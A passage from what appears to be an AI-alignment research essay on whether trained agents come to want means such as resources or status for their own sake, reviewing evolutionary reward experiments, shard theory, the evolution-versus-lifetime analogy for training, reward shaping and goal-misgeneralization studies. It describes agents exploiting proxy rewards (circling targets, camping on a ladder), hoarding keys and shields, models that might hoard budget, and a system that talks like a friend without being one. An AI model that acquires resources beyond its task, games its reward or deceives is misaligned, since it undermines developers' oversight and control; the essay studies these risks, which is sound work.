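An earlier experiment shows that such a desire can be useful only within a narrow range of strengths. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put food in one corner of the same grid and water in another. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Among 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best pure fitness reward gave a hungry agent less reward when it was thirsty than when it wasn't. The best difference was 0.04, and only values close to that helped. When the difference was too large, agents drank plenty and ate too little.

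In Singh and colleagues' other experiment, the means was exploration. A bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors and couldn't see a worm until it got there. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves carefully, but wrongly assumed that what it could see at the moment told it everything relevant. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck expecting worms where it had found them before, and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function rewarded eating but put more weight on doing things the bird hadn't done recently, and with it the bird ate about 409.

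The bird rewarded only for worms had the right goal but still did worse than chance, because its model of the world was wrong in a way that more planning couldn't fix. A liking for novelty made up for this. The case is extreme because the bird was given a model that could not represent where the next worm might be. A bird with a better memory would have needed the liking for novelty much less.

In all these experiments, the researchers defined fitness and compared reward functions themselves. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let reward functions spread through reproduction instead. Their simulated animals gained energy by eating and spent it by moving and staying alive. Those with more energy were more likely to have a child and less likely to die. Each newborn had to learn how to behave from scratch, but it inherited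 the sizes of its rewards for eating and moving from its parent, with small random changes. Both rewards were near zero at the start of the simulation.

After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for eating was almost always positive in all five runs. The reward for moving was slightly negative in three runs, as expected given that movement costs energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that enjoying movement helps newborns find their first meals, although it wastes energy in adults that already know how to forage. So chance can determine whether agents in the same environment evolve a desire for a means or an aversion to it.

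Rewards also evolved much less in a smaller world where food was easier to get and the animals ate more than four times as much per step, presumably because animals with unhelpful rewards survived anyway. When Kanagawa and Doya added a second food with a fifth of the energy, the reward for it was less stable than the reward for normal food. Selection acts only weakly on the desire for a means that brings little benefit or that everyone gets easily.

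The simulation confirms that births and deaths alone can produce a desire for a means. It can't show that this desire beats a desire for offspring, because none of the animals could have inherited a reward for having offspring.

### When to expect an inborn desire

These models suggest that selection will favour a terminal desire for a means when the means pays off in most of the species' environments, the payoff is delayed or hard to observe, and individuals are too limited to work out the connection themselves.

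If a means is useful only in some places, individuals should learn to desire it there rather than be born desiring it. In the boxes experiment, opening boxes was useful in every environment, but any given corner held a box in only half of them, so an inborn desire for one corner would often have wasted the agent's time. The experiment did not test this directly, because the reward functions could not depend on where the agent was. A learned desire of this kind should usually fade if the means stops being useful.

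If the means leads quickly and visibly to the end, an individual that wants the end will discover the means without help, as in courtship. The desire for the means can then remain instrumental.

If individuals have good information and plenty of time to learn, an inborn desire for the means adds little and may do harm by overriding their better judgement. This prediction is about what selection favours over many generations, and it does not imply that a person who becomes better informed will lose the desire. Rayo and Robson note that the desires they describe may no longer be optimal in a world with contraception.

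One reason for caution in applying these models to humans is that they assume selection finds the best desires available, or close to it. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this assumption by pointing out that a mutation could easily make an animal like steak a little more, whereas inborn knowledge of nutrition would require an enormous number of lucky changes. Their argument is plausible for tastes, but it is less clear that a few small mutations could produce a desire for something as abstract as other people's respect.

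The models also leave out teaching. Robson and Robalino's animal makes mistakes because it has only its own experience to go on. If human elders can teach children what worked for earlier generations, the case for an inborn desire is weaker, at least for things that people can put into words. The human mind also may not have anything like a single utility function. Vromen argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that these ideas give a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. If people mostly rely on specialised mechanisms and simple rules of thumb, a person could seek rank among workmates without having a general desire for rank.

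### Status

Status meets the first condition fairly well, since the modest link between men's rank and their number of children holds across ways of life. But what earns respect varies widely, from hunting skill in one society to exam results in another. The models would therefore predict that people are born wanting respect and learn locally how to get it, much as the agents liked opening boxes but had to learn where the boxes were. Robson similarly describes status as an indirect but informative signal of fitness.

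Some of the benefits of status are also slow and hard to trace. A man who gains respect at twenty may have more surviving children at fifty, but he can't know how many he would have had at a lower rank. Other benefits, such as a chief's extra fish, are quick and obvious, and the reasoning about courtship applies to them. So the models support a terminal desire for status only to the extent that its hidden benefits mattered to our ancestors beyond the visible ones. No one has measured how these benefits compare.

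The concern with status could also be instrumental. Robson describes a 1992 model by Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite in which people have ordinary selfish desires and compete for relative wealth only because it determines whom they can marry. Robson wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet given a definitive evolutionary account of the concern with status. Rayo and Robson later sketched an account in which people do well to follow their neighbours' choices, because those choices reveal what the neighbours know. This could explain why people want to match their neighbours, which is different from wanting to outrank them.

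### Wealth

Money fails the first condition, because coins have existed for less than three thousand years and most human evolution took place without them. Robson and Robalino note that hunter-gatherers had no real opportunity to save or borrow. Money also fails the second condition, because its benefits are quick and visible. A child given a coin can find out what it is for the same afternoon. The models therefore predict that people are not born wanting money, and that they will lose interest in a particular kind of money when it stops buying things, which is roughly what happens when a government cancels banknotes. Rayo and Robson similarly list prestige among the things people want as ends, and call money the most salient example of something people want only as a means.

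Wealth in a broader sense is harder to judge. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that nobody can learn from experience that famine may follow generations of plenty, so selection may have had to make people want to eat more than they think they need. The same argument could apply to keeping stores of food or large herds, among peoples who have done so for long enough. It would predict a desire for reserves, but there is no obvious reason for that desire to extend to shares or yachts. Robson suggests that luxuries appeal to people because they raise social standing. If so, much of the desire for wealth would be instrumental, serving an older desire for status.

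A miser's love of money would then have to come mainly from learning within his lifetime, as Mill thought. Rewards that are only learned usually lose their appeal once they can no longer bring other rewards, but a miser's savings seldom reach that point, because they can still buy things even if he never spends them.

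## Is AI training more like evolution or like learning within a lifetime?

People are born with some desires and pick up others from experience. AI training could resemble either process. The difference matters because experience can often remove a desire it created, but rarely one that a person was born with.

### How a means becomes rewarding

Food and warmth are primary reinforcers, which means animals find them rewarding without having to learn to. A secondary reinforcer becomes rewarding only because it has often led to a primary one. In the 1930s the psychologist J. B. Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put tokens into a vending machine that gave them grapes. The chimpanzees then lifted a weighted lever to earn tokens, and they came to prefer tokens that bought grapes to brass ones that bought nothing.

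Researchers usually model this with a learned value function. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese. Leaving out the discount for delay, the mouse's estimate changes like this:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = old V(s) + αδ

Here s is hearing the sound, s′ is what comes next, and r is the reward received on the way. The prediction error, δ, is the difference between what the mouse found and what it expected. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets what fraction of the error is added to the estimate. If the cheese is worth 1 and α is 0.2, the sound's estimated value is 0.2 after one pairing, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten.

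The formula includes V(s′) as well as r, so a secondary reinforcer can teach new behaviour even when r is zero. Suppose the mouse now finds a lever that plays the sound but brings no cheese. The first press leads to the sound, which is worth 0.89, and this raises the value of pressing from 0 to 0.18. But each time the sound comes without cheese, its value falls by a fifth. The value of pressing climbs to about 0.37 after four or five presses, then falls to about 0.05 after twenty, a decline that psychologists call extinction.

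Money is an unusually strong secondary reinforcer because, as Mill said, it serves so many wants. A chimpanzee that has had enough grapes has little interest in a token that buys only grapes. The modern account replaces Mill's association of ideas with prediction errors.

### What happens when the payoff stops

Extinction in real animals doesn't follow the formula exactly. A response that has died out often comes back after a rest, or when the animal leaves the room where the reward stopped. So animals seem to learn that the reward has stopped in that place and for the time being, while keeping much of what they learned before. Behaviour that was rewarded only occasionally also takes longer to die out than behaviour that was always rewarded, probably because a run of failures is less surprising. A saver whose reserves have rescued her twice in thirty years may therefore take a very long time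 to learn that she no longer needs them.

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that some learned motives never die out. An adult motive, in his view, can grow out of an earlier one and then stop depending on it, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He called this functional autonomy. His examples in 1937 included the miser and a former sailor who had gone to sea to earn a living and still longed for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker.

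Functional autonomy is almost exactly the change from an instrumental to a terminal desire, but Allport named it without explaining it. His cases have other possible explanations. The banker may miss the company, the exercise or being young, all of which would be rewarding whether or not they helped him earn a living. The miser's money can still buy things, so his desire for it may still be instrumental.

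### Does the brain mark its means as means?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might work like the brain, thinks the brain's algorithms make no deep distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. In his account, when a thought comes to mind, older parts of the brain assess how good it is, and a good assessment makes the person more likely to act on it. This computation looks the same whether the thought is good for its own sake or for what it leads to.

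Byrnes gives the example of his first smartphone. At first, when he thought of taking it out and checking Twitter, only checking Twitter appealed to him. After a while, taking out the phone became appealing by itself, and he would find it in his hand with no idea why. The learning process had attached some of the reward to whatever he was thinking when the reward came. Byrnes adds that this process can pick the wrong thing, as when someone who wins a prize credits their lucky underwear. It also favours the first explanation it finds, because once something predicts the reward well, no prediction error remains for the brain to learn from.

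As evidence, Byrnes cites a survey in which some people said it matters for its own sake whether the world contains beautiful things, even deep underground where nobody will see them. He was most struck by the people who had never thought about it and had to work out an answer. He suggests that they should have already known the answer if the brain kept means and ends separate. This is suggestive at best, since people often can't report things their brains keep track of.

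Byrnes's account allows for the devaluation experiments, though they seem to count against it. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less for a pellet that disgusted them, so their brains must have stored what the lever was for. In his view, a rat that thinks of pressing and then eating will lose interest when eating loses its appeal, just as he would not have taken out his phone for a website that had shut down. Only a thought that has become appealing by itself should keep its appeal when the payoff disappears. If he is right, terminal and instrumental desires differ in how they respond to that loss, and nobody should expect to find labels in the brain that distinguish them.

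De Font-Reaulx reaches a related conclusion by asking what reward corresponds to in people. If it is the signal from primary reinforcers, then love and science are only ways to get more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If it is success at a person's own final goals, the theory doesn't explain how people acquire new goals. He proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about a quantity the mind tries to estimate, just as light on the retina is evidence of how far away something is. He calls this quantity basic value. On his view, every desire is an estimate of basic value, so no desire is purely terminal or purely instrumental.

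On this view a miser overestimates the value of money, and good evidence should lower her estimate. That evidence can come from reading as well as from experience. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. A miser with a terminal desire for money would accept all the evidence about what it can do for her and still want it. Both kinds of miser probably exist, and a conversation might be enough to tell them apart.

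### How much of human desire is learned?

In shard theory, a person's values are made up of thousands of shards, which are learned influences on decisions that are active in some contexts and that past reward has strengthened. The AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), when Turner was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They give the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, this becomes a lasting influence on what the person does around friends.

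A shard doesn't have to make plans itself. If recalling juice has led a baby to plan how to get some, reinforcement strengthens the recall as well as the drinking, so the baby may recall juice again in similar situations. Shard theory suggests that what looks like a single desire for money may be several desires. A man might haggle fiercely over vegetables because he grew up in a market and take pride in his salary because his colleagues discuss theirs, yet never look at his pension.

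Pope and Turner think most values must be learned because the genome can specify so little. Genes can build a sensor for sugar on the tongue, but they can't easily build a fear of death. The concept of death forms during life and ends up in different neurons in different people, so genes have no fixed set of neurons to connect the fear to. Pope and Turner therefore describe the innate reward system as crude, and think people build everything more abstract on top of it by learning. By the same reasoning, genes can't easily build a desire for money or rank.

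Byrnes accepts much of this, including the point about death. Shard theory borrowed heavily from his work. He likes a particular chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and he had to learn to like each of them because no gene specifies them. But he doesn't think the innate rewards are crude. He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult has learned to like. He thinks they include social drives, such as a drive to be liked and admired and perhaps one to have high status within a group.

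If Byrnes is right that admiration is innately rewarding, it is a primary reinforcer, and people should still want it when it stops bringing anything else. If it is rewarding only because admired people get more food and help, it is a secondary reinforcer, like money. The evolutionary models support an innate desire for respect, but only to the extent that its hidden benefits mattered. Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the brain would recognise admiration, and that some of what looks like instinct may be learned, as when a child learns not to annoy someone who hits people.

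Some critics of shard theory cite heritability studies, which find that genes strongly influence adult personality and that upbringing has little lasting effect. Byrnes's *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* argues that we should expect this if people learn their desires from innate rewards that differ between people. Parents may praise a child a few times a day, while a child who enjoys defiance rewards herself for it perhaps 3,000 times. As an adult, she tries other friends, jobs and cities and settles into whatever suits her innate rewards. Heritability is therefore good evidence that innate rewards matter, but it reveals little about how detailed they are.

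### Two ways to compare training with biology

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the result, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. Policy gradient methods use the same idea to increase reward.

People who compare AI training with biology disagree about which biological process it matches. Some compare it to evolution, with gradient training shaping the weights as natural selection shapes the genome. Others compare it to the way a lifetime of learning changes the connections in a brain, and in this comparison the developers take the place of evolution.

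| AI development | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Developers writing code and choosing rewards | No close counterpart | Natural selection |
| Gradient training | Natural selection | Learning from experience |
| Reward in training | Reproductive success | Innate rewards, such as sweetness |
| Network weights | Genome | Connections between brain cells |
| Trained model at work | A person living a life | An adult thinking and acting |

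Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, uses a mathematical argument to defend the comparison with evolution. Under a few assumptions, natural selection changes the average of any trait in the direction that raises fitness, and does so faster where the trait affects fitness more steeply. If slightly thicker fur helps foxes survive, fur gets thicker over the generations. Gradient descent calculates such a direction exactly and with much less computation. This similarity doesn't settle whether training is more like evolution than like learning within a lifetime, because the mouse's estimates also move in small steps that reduce an error. The dispute is mainly about what changes at each step, and whether that includes the desires themselves.

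Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the comparison with evolution. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that evolution and AI training both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Neither process checks why the behaviour occurs. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of the human taste for sugar and fat, which stopped serving people well once they could make Oreos. He expects that the helpfulness of today's AI systems won't survive a similar change in what they can do.

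### Pope's case for the lifetime mapping

The usual story about sweet food leaves out learning within a lifetime, which Pope adds in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Selection left people with brains that reward eating sugar and fat. A person today tries ice cream, gets the reward, and becomes more inclined to seek out ice cream. Companies then profit by making food that triggers the reward as strongly as possible. People acquire the desire for ice cream by eating it, and evolution supplied only the rewards and the ability to learn from them.

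Pope concludes that evolution can shape desires only indirectly. Selection acts on genes, genes set up a learning process and its rewards, and the learning process produces the desires. He compares evolution's task to getting a plane to land at a particular airport by controlling only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour rewards that would make people value fitness. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that determine an AI's decisions. An AI will also presumably have some concept of what people want while developers are still training it.

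Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of a similar learner on different data. People who compare AI training to evolution often treat the savannah as the training environment and the modern world as deployment, but nobody alive today learned anything on the savannah. The difference between what ancestral and modern humans want is therefore not an example of a trained system behaving unexpectedly in new conditions.

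In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope added that brains and language models seem to learn in similar ways. Both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, and a smaller amount of reinforcement directs what they have learned. He took this as a sign that researchers looking for what works had found much the same solution as evolution.

I think Pope is right about the structure. Developers choose a learning algorithm and a reward function, as selection did, and training then changes the decision-maker while it acts, as experience does. But he concludes from the ice cream example that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, which is of little help when the model is learning to want a means. Asking for a larger budget is a good action on a task that needs one, and rewarding it causes a problem only later, if the model has learned to want larger budgets on tasks that don't need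 them.

### Why others still compare training with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent adjusts a mind directly while selection works through genes, but they expect this difference to make training produce less kindness than evolution did in humans, even in an environment just like the one where humans evolved. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to produce a whole brain. It has no room for a complete guide to lying, so when our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve that. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce a system that talks like a friend without being one.

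If this argument is correct, it also weakens the case for expecting an acquisitive drive, though it doesn't rule one out. A small genome can't list every occasion when a store of food will help, so a general liking for stores may be the best it can do. A network with hundreds of billions of weights has room for a separate rule for each kind of task, instead of relying on one general drive. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves guessed that a large language model from 2024 was "an enormous collection of relatively shallow memorized policy-patterns", with some deeper structures. They expected later models to be less shallow, and they note that gradient descent still somewhat favors simple solutions.

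Pope holds that once we understand why something happened in human evolution, and see that the cause is missing from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since the mechanism is never quite the same. Pope is right that a known mechanism should count for more than a resemblance. But evolution can still provide a counterexample to a general claim, such as the claim that selecting for something always produces a desire for it. Few men try to donate to sperm banks, even though donating could give them many more biological children.

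Byrnes prefers the lifetime mapping but agrees that evolution is a perfectly good example of how a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal, or even know what it is. He wrote this in reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question CuriousApe11 (2023) posted on the forum LessWrong. He also suspected that the dispute about AI is partly a dispute about how much people learn within their lifetimes. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides, who give lifetime learning a smaller role. If selection built the desire for rank into the brain fairly directly, then evolution is an optimizer that installed a desire for a means, and the evolution mapping looks better than Pope's, which looks better if people learn most of what they want.

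Byrnes doesn't find the lifetime mapping very reassuring either. He imagines that a designer called Ev built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have many descendants. She gave them a good learning algorithm and sensible rewards, including pain for injuries, pleasure in sweet food and an urge to explore. Then she left them alone. Their descendants explore video games without leaving the house, worry about the position of Jupiter, and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ev stands for the developers, and she went wrong because she couldn't foresee what people would learn to want in a world they had changed.

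*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes instead that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder has a purpose and can stop breeding from dogs that bite. Developers can likewise change the training if they notice a model grabbing resources. But they can only correct behaviour that appears while they are looking, just as a breeder may miss that a dog bites strangers if only familiar people handle it at the kennel.

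### What the mappings predict about an acquisitive drive

If training is like evolution, a model starts each task with what training built into it, much as a baby starts life with inborn tastes. The conditions that favour an inborn desire for a means should then apply to training too. Developers should worry most about resources that helped on nearly all the training tasks, but only after a delay, and that the model could not easily connect with success by its own reasoning. A desire for such resources would persist even where it was useless, as the taste for sugar has. A model capable enough to work out when to gather resources would have less need of this desire.

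Under the lifetime mapping, a resource is more like a secondary reinforcer. A model comes to want it because getting it led to reward, and the breadth of that desire depends on where this happened and what the learning process credited for the reward. A model might come to value money in general, or only the act of filling in a particular request form. The desire should weaken somewhat if later training includes many tasks on which gathering the resource wastes effort. Developers have more control if this mapping holds, but they could still produce a model that hoards money for its own sake, because extinction can't occur if money helps on every training task.

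The comparison with secondary reinforcers fits some training methods more closely than others. The sound could teach the mouse to press a lever because the sound's value entered into the mouse's next prediction error. Some methods for training language models have no value function. They score a whole attempt at the end and make every action in it more or less likely. Money acquired halfway through such an attempt produces no learning signal of its own. The model may still come to want money, but only because wanting it helped produce attempts that scored well.

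This also changes what happens when the means stops paying. Suppose a model asks for extra budget on 90 per cent of attempts, and developers move it to tasks where the budget neither helps nor costs anything. Attempts with and without the request now have the same average score, so the pushes towards asking and away from it cancel out:

E[(score − expected score) × ∇ log π(a|s)] = 0

The average includes both cases where the model asks and cases where it doesn't. The mouse's estimate of the sound fell because it was a prediction that proved wrong, but a policy gradient corrects only actions that affect the score. Since asking doesn't affect the score, the model will keep asking about as often as before, apart from random drift and side effects of other training. To train the request away, developers would have to make asking lower the score, either through its consequences or through a direct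 penalty.

### After the weights stop changing

Animals keep learning as long as they live. Byrnes argues that people mostly do too, and that desires from childhood usually give way when circumstances change, with exceptions such as regional accents and some phobias. A language model normally stops learning in this sense when developers finish training it. Its weights are then fixed, so it can ask for useless budget a million times without becoming less inclined to ask again. In this respect a fixed model resembles a genome during a single lifetime, and the comparison with evolution fits better than Pope's account suggests.

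A fixed model can still change its behaviour within a task. It can read that the budget is useless, or notice that its last three requests achieved nothing, and reason that it should stop asking. De Font-Reaulx describes a similar case, in which someone reads how many calories are in a donut and is put off. Some researchers compare what a model picks up within one conversation to lifetime learning, and training to evolution. The comparison is reasonable, but what the model picks up disappears when the conversation ends, unless it has kept notes or the developers train it on a record of the conversation.

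Recognizing that something is useless can remove a desire for it only if the desire is instrumental. A model that wanted budget for its own sake could agree that the budget served no purpose and still ask for it, just as knowing about nutrition doesn't make cake taste worse. A model that had learned to ask whenever it saw a familiar request form might do so before any reasoning.

Future AI systems may not have fixed weights. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects that human-level AI will have to keep updating itself as it works, as people do even during a conversation. He contrasts this with GPT-3, an early large language model that stopped learning once it was trained. A system that kept learning could lose a desire for resources through extinction, but it could also acquire one during use, after the developers had finished testing it.

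For now, fixed weights make it easier to test how a model acts when a resource becomes useless. Researchers don't have to prevent learning during the test, as Adams and Dickinson had to with their rats. They can also run the same test thousands of times from the same starting point, changing only what they tell the model.

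## What do agents that value a means do when the means is plentiful?

If a resource that was scarce in training is plentiful later, an agent with an instrumental desire for it should take what it needs and leave the rest, while an agent with a terminal desire for it should keep gathering. This is close to a devaluation test, because extra units eventually stop being useful. Researchers have run versions of this test on small agents in simple games, where they know the reward function exactly.

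It matters what an agent was rewarded for, since it might gather too much of a means simply because its reward function rewards gathering. It's more surprising if an agent that was rewarded only for the end keeps pursuing the means when more of it has no use.

### Rewards that pay for the means

Programmers often reward progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never succeed by chance. But rewarding progress easily goes wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a simulated bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without ever arriving. In a boat race that OpenAI described in 2016, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it kept circling through the same targets and never finished the lap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a football robot that earns a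 bonus for getting the ball and can earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring a goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The programmer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for how promising it is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later reward. Suppose Φ is 1 when the agent holds a key and 0 when it doesn't, and γ is 0.9. The agent earns 0.9 for picking up the key. Each further step with the key costs it 0.1, because 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and using the key costs it 1. If it picks up the key, holds it for one step and then uses it, the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0. If it keeps the key forever, the small charges add up to 0.9 and the total is again zero.

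So the agent gains nothing overall from the bonus, whether it uses the key or hoards it, and whatever behaviour was best without the bonus is still best with it. The agent only gets some of the reward earlier, which can speed up learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make the wrong behaviour optimal in some environment. The agent riding the bicycle would have gained nothing by circling if it had lost as much reward for riding away from the goal as it got for riding towards it.

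Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what can happen when the agent never has to pay the bonus back. They describe the mistake as conflating a state's reward with its value. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of each state under the best behaviour, measured as how much more than average the agent can expect to earn from then on. A proxy reward r̂, on which developers train the agent, conflates the two to degree β if there are numbers c > 0 and k such that

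cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

with β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. When β is 1, the proxy rewards a good position exactly as if it were success.

The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the means −1 because using it is a nuisance, and the goal 20. An agent that tries to leave the common state has a 1-in-50 chance per step of reaching the means. From there it can stay put or move on to the goal, and the goal always leads back to the common state. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal, so its true reward is (20 − 1)/52 = 19/52, or about 0.37 per step.

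Now suppose a developer sets the proxy reward at the means to 1 to encourage the agent to reach it. Cycling through all three states then earns an average proxy reward of (20 + 1)/52 = 21/52, or about 0.40 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy is to reach the means and never leave, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world.

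The developer would have made the same mistake with any proxy reward above about 0.39 at the means, which corresponds to a β of about 0.07 in the definition. The means has a value 18.3 higher than the common state, almost as much as the goal's 19.6, because an agent at the means is one step from the goal. Even a small share of that value outweighs the nuisance. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. If the degree of conflation stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the agent will stay at the means forever once the goal's reward is large enough and leaving the common state is slow enough.

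If the developer had given the agent the extra 2 points once, when it arrived at the means, and taken them back when it left, cycling would still have earned 19/52 per step and staying would have averaged −1, so the agent would have earned more by cycling.

The example also depends on a deliberately low chance, one in 50, of leaving the common state. If the chance were one in two, cycling would earn 21/4, or 5.25, per step by the same proxy, and the agent would have no reason to stop at the means. The agent gets stuck only if it can't revisit the goal often and can stay at the means. The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues think real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition exactly.

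They do give a reason to expect something similar in practice. Developers often have people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, then train a model to predict the rewards behind those choices. A person may prefer a clip that ends with the agent beside a key because of what the agent could do next, but the usual method assumes the choice depends only on what happened in the clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people judge single steps in this way, then with enough data the learned reward is the value plus a constant. They imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. A cured patient stops coming, but a patient who holds off washing for a minute can do so again in every session, so the therapist might never ask for more.

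*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on Atari games with rewards learned from people's comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it kept receiving learned reward for being there. This kind of exploitation persisted only when the researchers froze the reward model, so that human feedback could no longer correct it.

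Marklund and colleagues present the ladder as a case of conflation, and the result looks like one, but human foresight may not have caused it. In most of the Atari experiments, a program compared the clips using the game's own score. A clip that ends with the agent taking the key also shows the climb before it, so the reward model may have learned to reward both.

The agent on the ladder was doing what its reward function rewarded. Its behaviour is evidence that developers can reward a means by accident, but not that a network will pursue a means that was never rewarded.

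### Keys without chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one in training. In one experiment, an agent collected keys in a maze and used up one key for each chest it opened. It got a reward for every chest but none for the keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

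In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Collecting the spare keys earned no reward and delayed the reward from that chest. The agent still found its way through mazes it had never seen, so the change had not simply confused it. Langosco and colleagues describe what it had learned as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

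Training allowed this because keys always ran out before chests did, so every key was worth fetching. In such mazes, an agent that fetches every key would behave the same way as one that fetches keys only while it has chests to open. Both would earn the same reward, so the reward gave no advantage to the agent the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may have been easier to learn because it succeeds more often than opening chests. They compare this with Singh and colleagues' finding that limited learners can do better when rewarded for something other than fitness. However, Singh and colleagues put the reward for opening boxes into the reward function, while here the pursuit of keys arose in the trained network.

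The game displays the player's keys in the top right corner of the screen. The agent also sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these pictures while a chest stood unopened, even though it had seen the same display throughout training. This suggests that it was pursuing things that look like keys, with little grasp of what it means to have one.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

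In the keys experiment, the researchers changed the ratio between training and test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which an agent's own success makes the means useless. The agent moved around a grid with apples, monsters and shields. It gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster. A shield was worth nothing in itself, but if a monster hit an agent that had one, both the monster and the shield disappeared.

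Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and then let it run for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes picked up shields only about as often as a random agent once the monsters had gone, so including some time without monsters in training was enough to prevent this behavior.

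The briefly trained agent's behaviour lay between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there was danger. This is easier to describe as a tendency to prefer shields, present even without a monster in sight but stronger with one, than as either having or lacking a desire for them.

Another agent kept pursuing a means after it had become harmful. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it often had a partner that visited them correctly. It learned to follow the partner, though only the spheres brought reward. When Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its recent reward, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong. Its training also included predicting where the partner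 was, which may have encouraged it to pay attention to the partner.

Something similar can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of a dialogue in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Asking questions is a useful way to gather information, which is a resource, but here the model already had the information. It was probably just copying the pattern of the examples, and few people would say it desired to ask questions. The agents that collected keys and shields may sometimes have done so for similarly mundane reasons.

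### Training with a surplus

The obvious remedy is to include mazes with spare keys in training. Langosco and colleagues tried a similar approach in another game, in which an agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level because the coin was always there. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a new version of the keys-and-chests task. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the levels that revealed whether agents overvalued keys had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agents kept putting too much effort into keys until about 10 per cent of the training levels had more keys than chests.

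Their explanation is that training never finds a perfect policy and stops at one that is good enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and surplus keys appear in one level in 1,000. An agent that gets those levels completely wrong loses at most 0.001 on average. If training can stop with an error of that size, it can produce an agent that always overcollects. This shows only that the failure is possible, since the argument doesn't determine which of the good-enough policies training will find.

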